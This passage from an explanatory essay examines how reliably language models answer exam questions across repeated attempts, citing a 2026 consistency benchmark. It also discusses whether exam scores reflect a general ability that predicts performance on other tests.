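A student who correctly adds two fractions in an exam can probably do it again the next day. A language model may give a different answer to exactly the same question, because it usually selects each token partly at random. Most exam studies don't measure this. Bender and colleagues did collect ten answers to each ENEM question from DeepSeek-R1, but they reported the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct. The same data can show how often every attempt is correct:

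chance that all k attempts are correct = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

As before, n is the number of answers collected and c is the number correct. If a model gets six of ten answers right (n = 10, c = 6), the chance that at least one of two answers drawn at random from the ten is correct is 87%, but the chance that both are correct is 15 ÷ 45, or 33%.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind benchmark built around this kind of consistency. It has 544 easy prompts in groups of four closely related versions. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front mugs have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

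A reliability test covered 18 models. The top five answered between 96% and 98% of individual prompts correctly on a single attempt, but their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4% when they had to be right across repeated runs and all the versions in a group. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) identifies the leader as GPT-6.2 Astra.

A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors falling at random, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴), so much of the fall for the leading models could come from occasional random errors. Weaker models had a more serious problem. Each of 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could solve at least 98.5% of the groups when allowed several attempts, but their consistency scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

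These results probably exaggerate how often the models fail at easy tasks in general. Each group started from a prompt that at least one of five earlier models had failed at least once in four attempts, and the researchers looked for failures that would surprise people. About 73% of the wrong answers were on tasks of visual perception, so the test is weak evidence about factual knowledge or reading. It is more relevant to exam papers with figures, where a model can get a question wrong by misreading a graph even if it could easily do the mathematics.

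Researchers could test a model's consistency without writing new questions by giving it the same ENEM paper ten times, with the options in a different order each time, and reporting how many questions it always got right. An average score of 95% could mean that the model misses the same nine of the 180 questions every time, which would show a fixed gap in its knowledge. It could also mean that the model misses a different nine each time, so it can answer every question but nobody can predict which answers will be wrong.

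### The case for a general ability

An exam score carries information about tasks outside the exam, because models that do well on one test usually do well on others. For example, the order of OpenAI's models on Brazil's entrance exams closely matched their order on MMLU and GPQA Diamond. Thellmann and colleagues cite three studies that found a strong general factor in models' abilities, meaning a shared component that helps explain their results on many tests. The same studies also found that this factor does not fully account for models' abilities.

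A simple version of the idea treats each score as the sum of general ability and something specific to the test. If two tests have equally large specific components, their correlation across models is:

correlation = G ÷ (G + S)

The correlation between models' scores on two tests is G ÷ (G + S), where G is the variance in general ability between the models and S is the variance from factors specific to one test, including luck. If general ability has a standard deviation of 15 points and the test-specific part has a standard deviation of 5, the correlation is 225 ÷ 250, or 0.90. An exam score would then be a very good guide to which models would do better on another test.

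This supports using exams to rank models of widely varying ability, but exams are less reliable for ranking the strongest models. If the standard deviation of general ability among those models is only 3 points and S stays the same, the correlation falls to 9 ÷ 34, or 0.26. Even within one subject, the ranking can depend on the exam. *Beyond Accuracy (2026)* finds that no model came first on all three of its multiple-choice statistics exams, though one exam had only eight such questions.

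Models' scores on different tests may also correlate partly because the tests share a format. In *None of the Others*, models' scores on the English MMLU and English UNED questions have a correlation of about 0.96. Their scores on the original MMLU questions and on versions with one option replaced have a correlation of only about 0.7. Replacing one option therefore changed the models' relative positions more than switching to a different test did. Most tests that researchers use to look for a general factor have fixed questions with known answers, so the factor may partly reflect skill at that kind of task.

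A correlation also describes differences between models, while someone who wants to use a model needs to know what that model can do. A weakness that every model shares, for example in the neglected parts of a syllabus, wouldn't lower the correlation. Similarly, the model that fails least often may still fail too often for someone calculating drug doses.

A high exam score is weakest as evidence of knowledge outside the curriculum. In the comparison by Thellmann and colleagues, for example, translated MMLU was a poor predictor of how models ranked on questions about Swedish people and events. A model's score on one school exam predicts its score on another reasonably well, but it predicts much less well how the model would answer questions about the bus routes in Recife, the rules of a local pension scheme or which mushrooms in a particular forest are poisonous.
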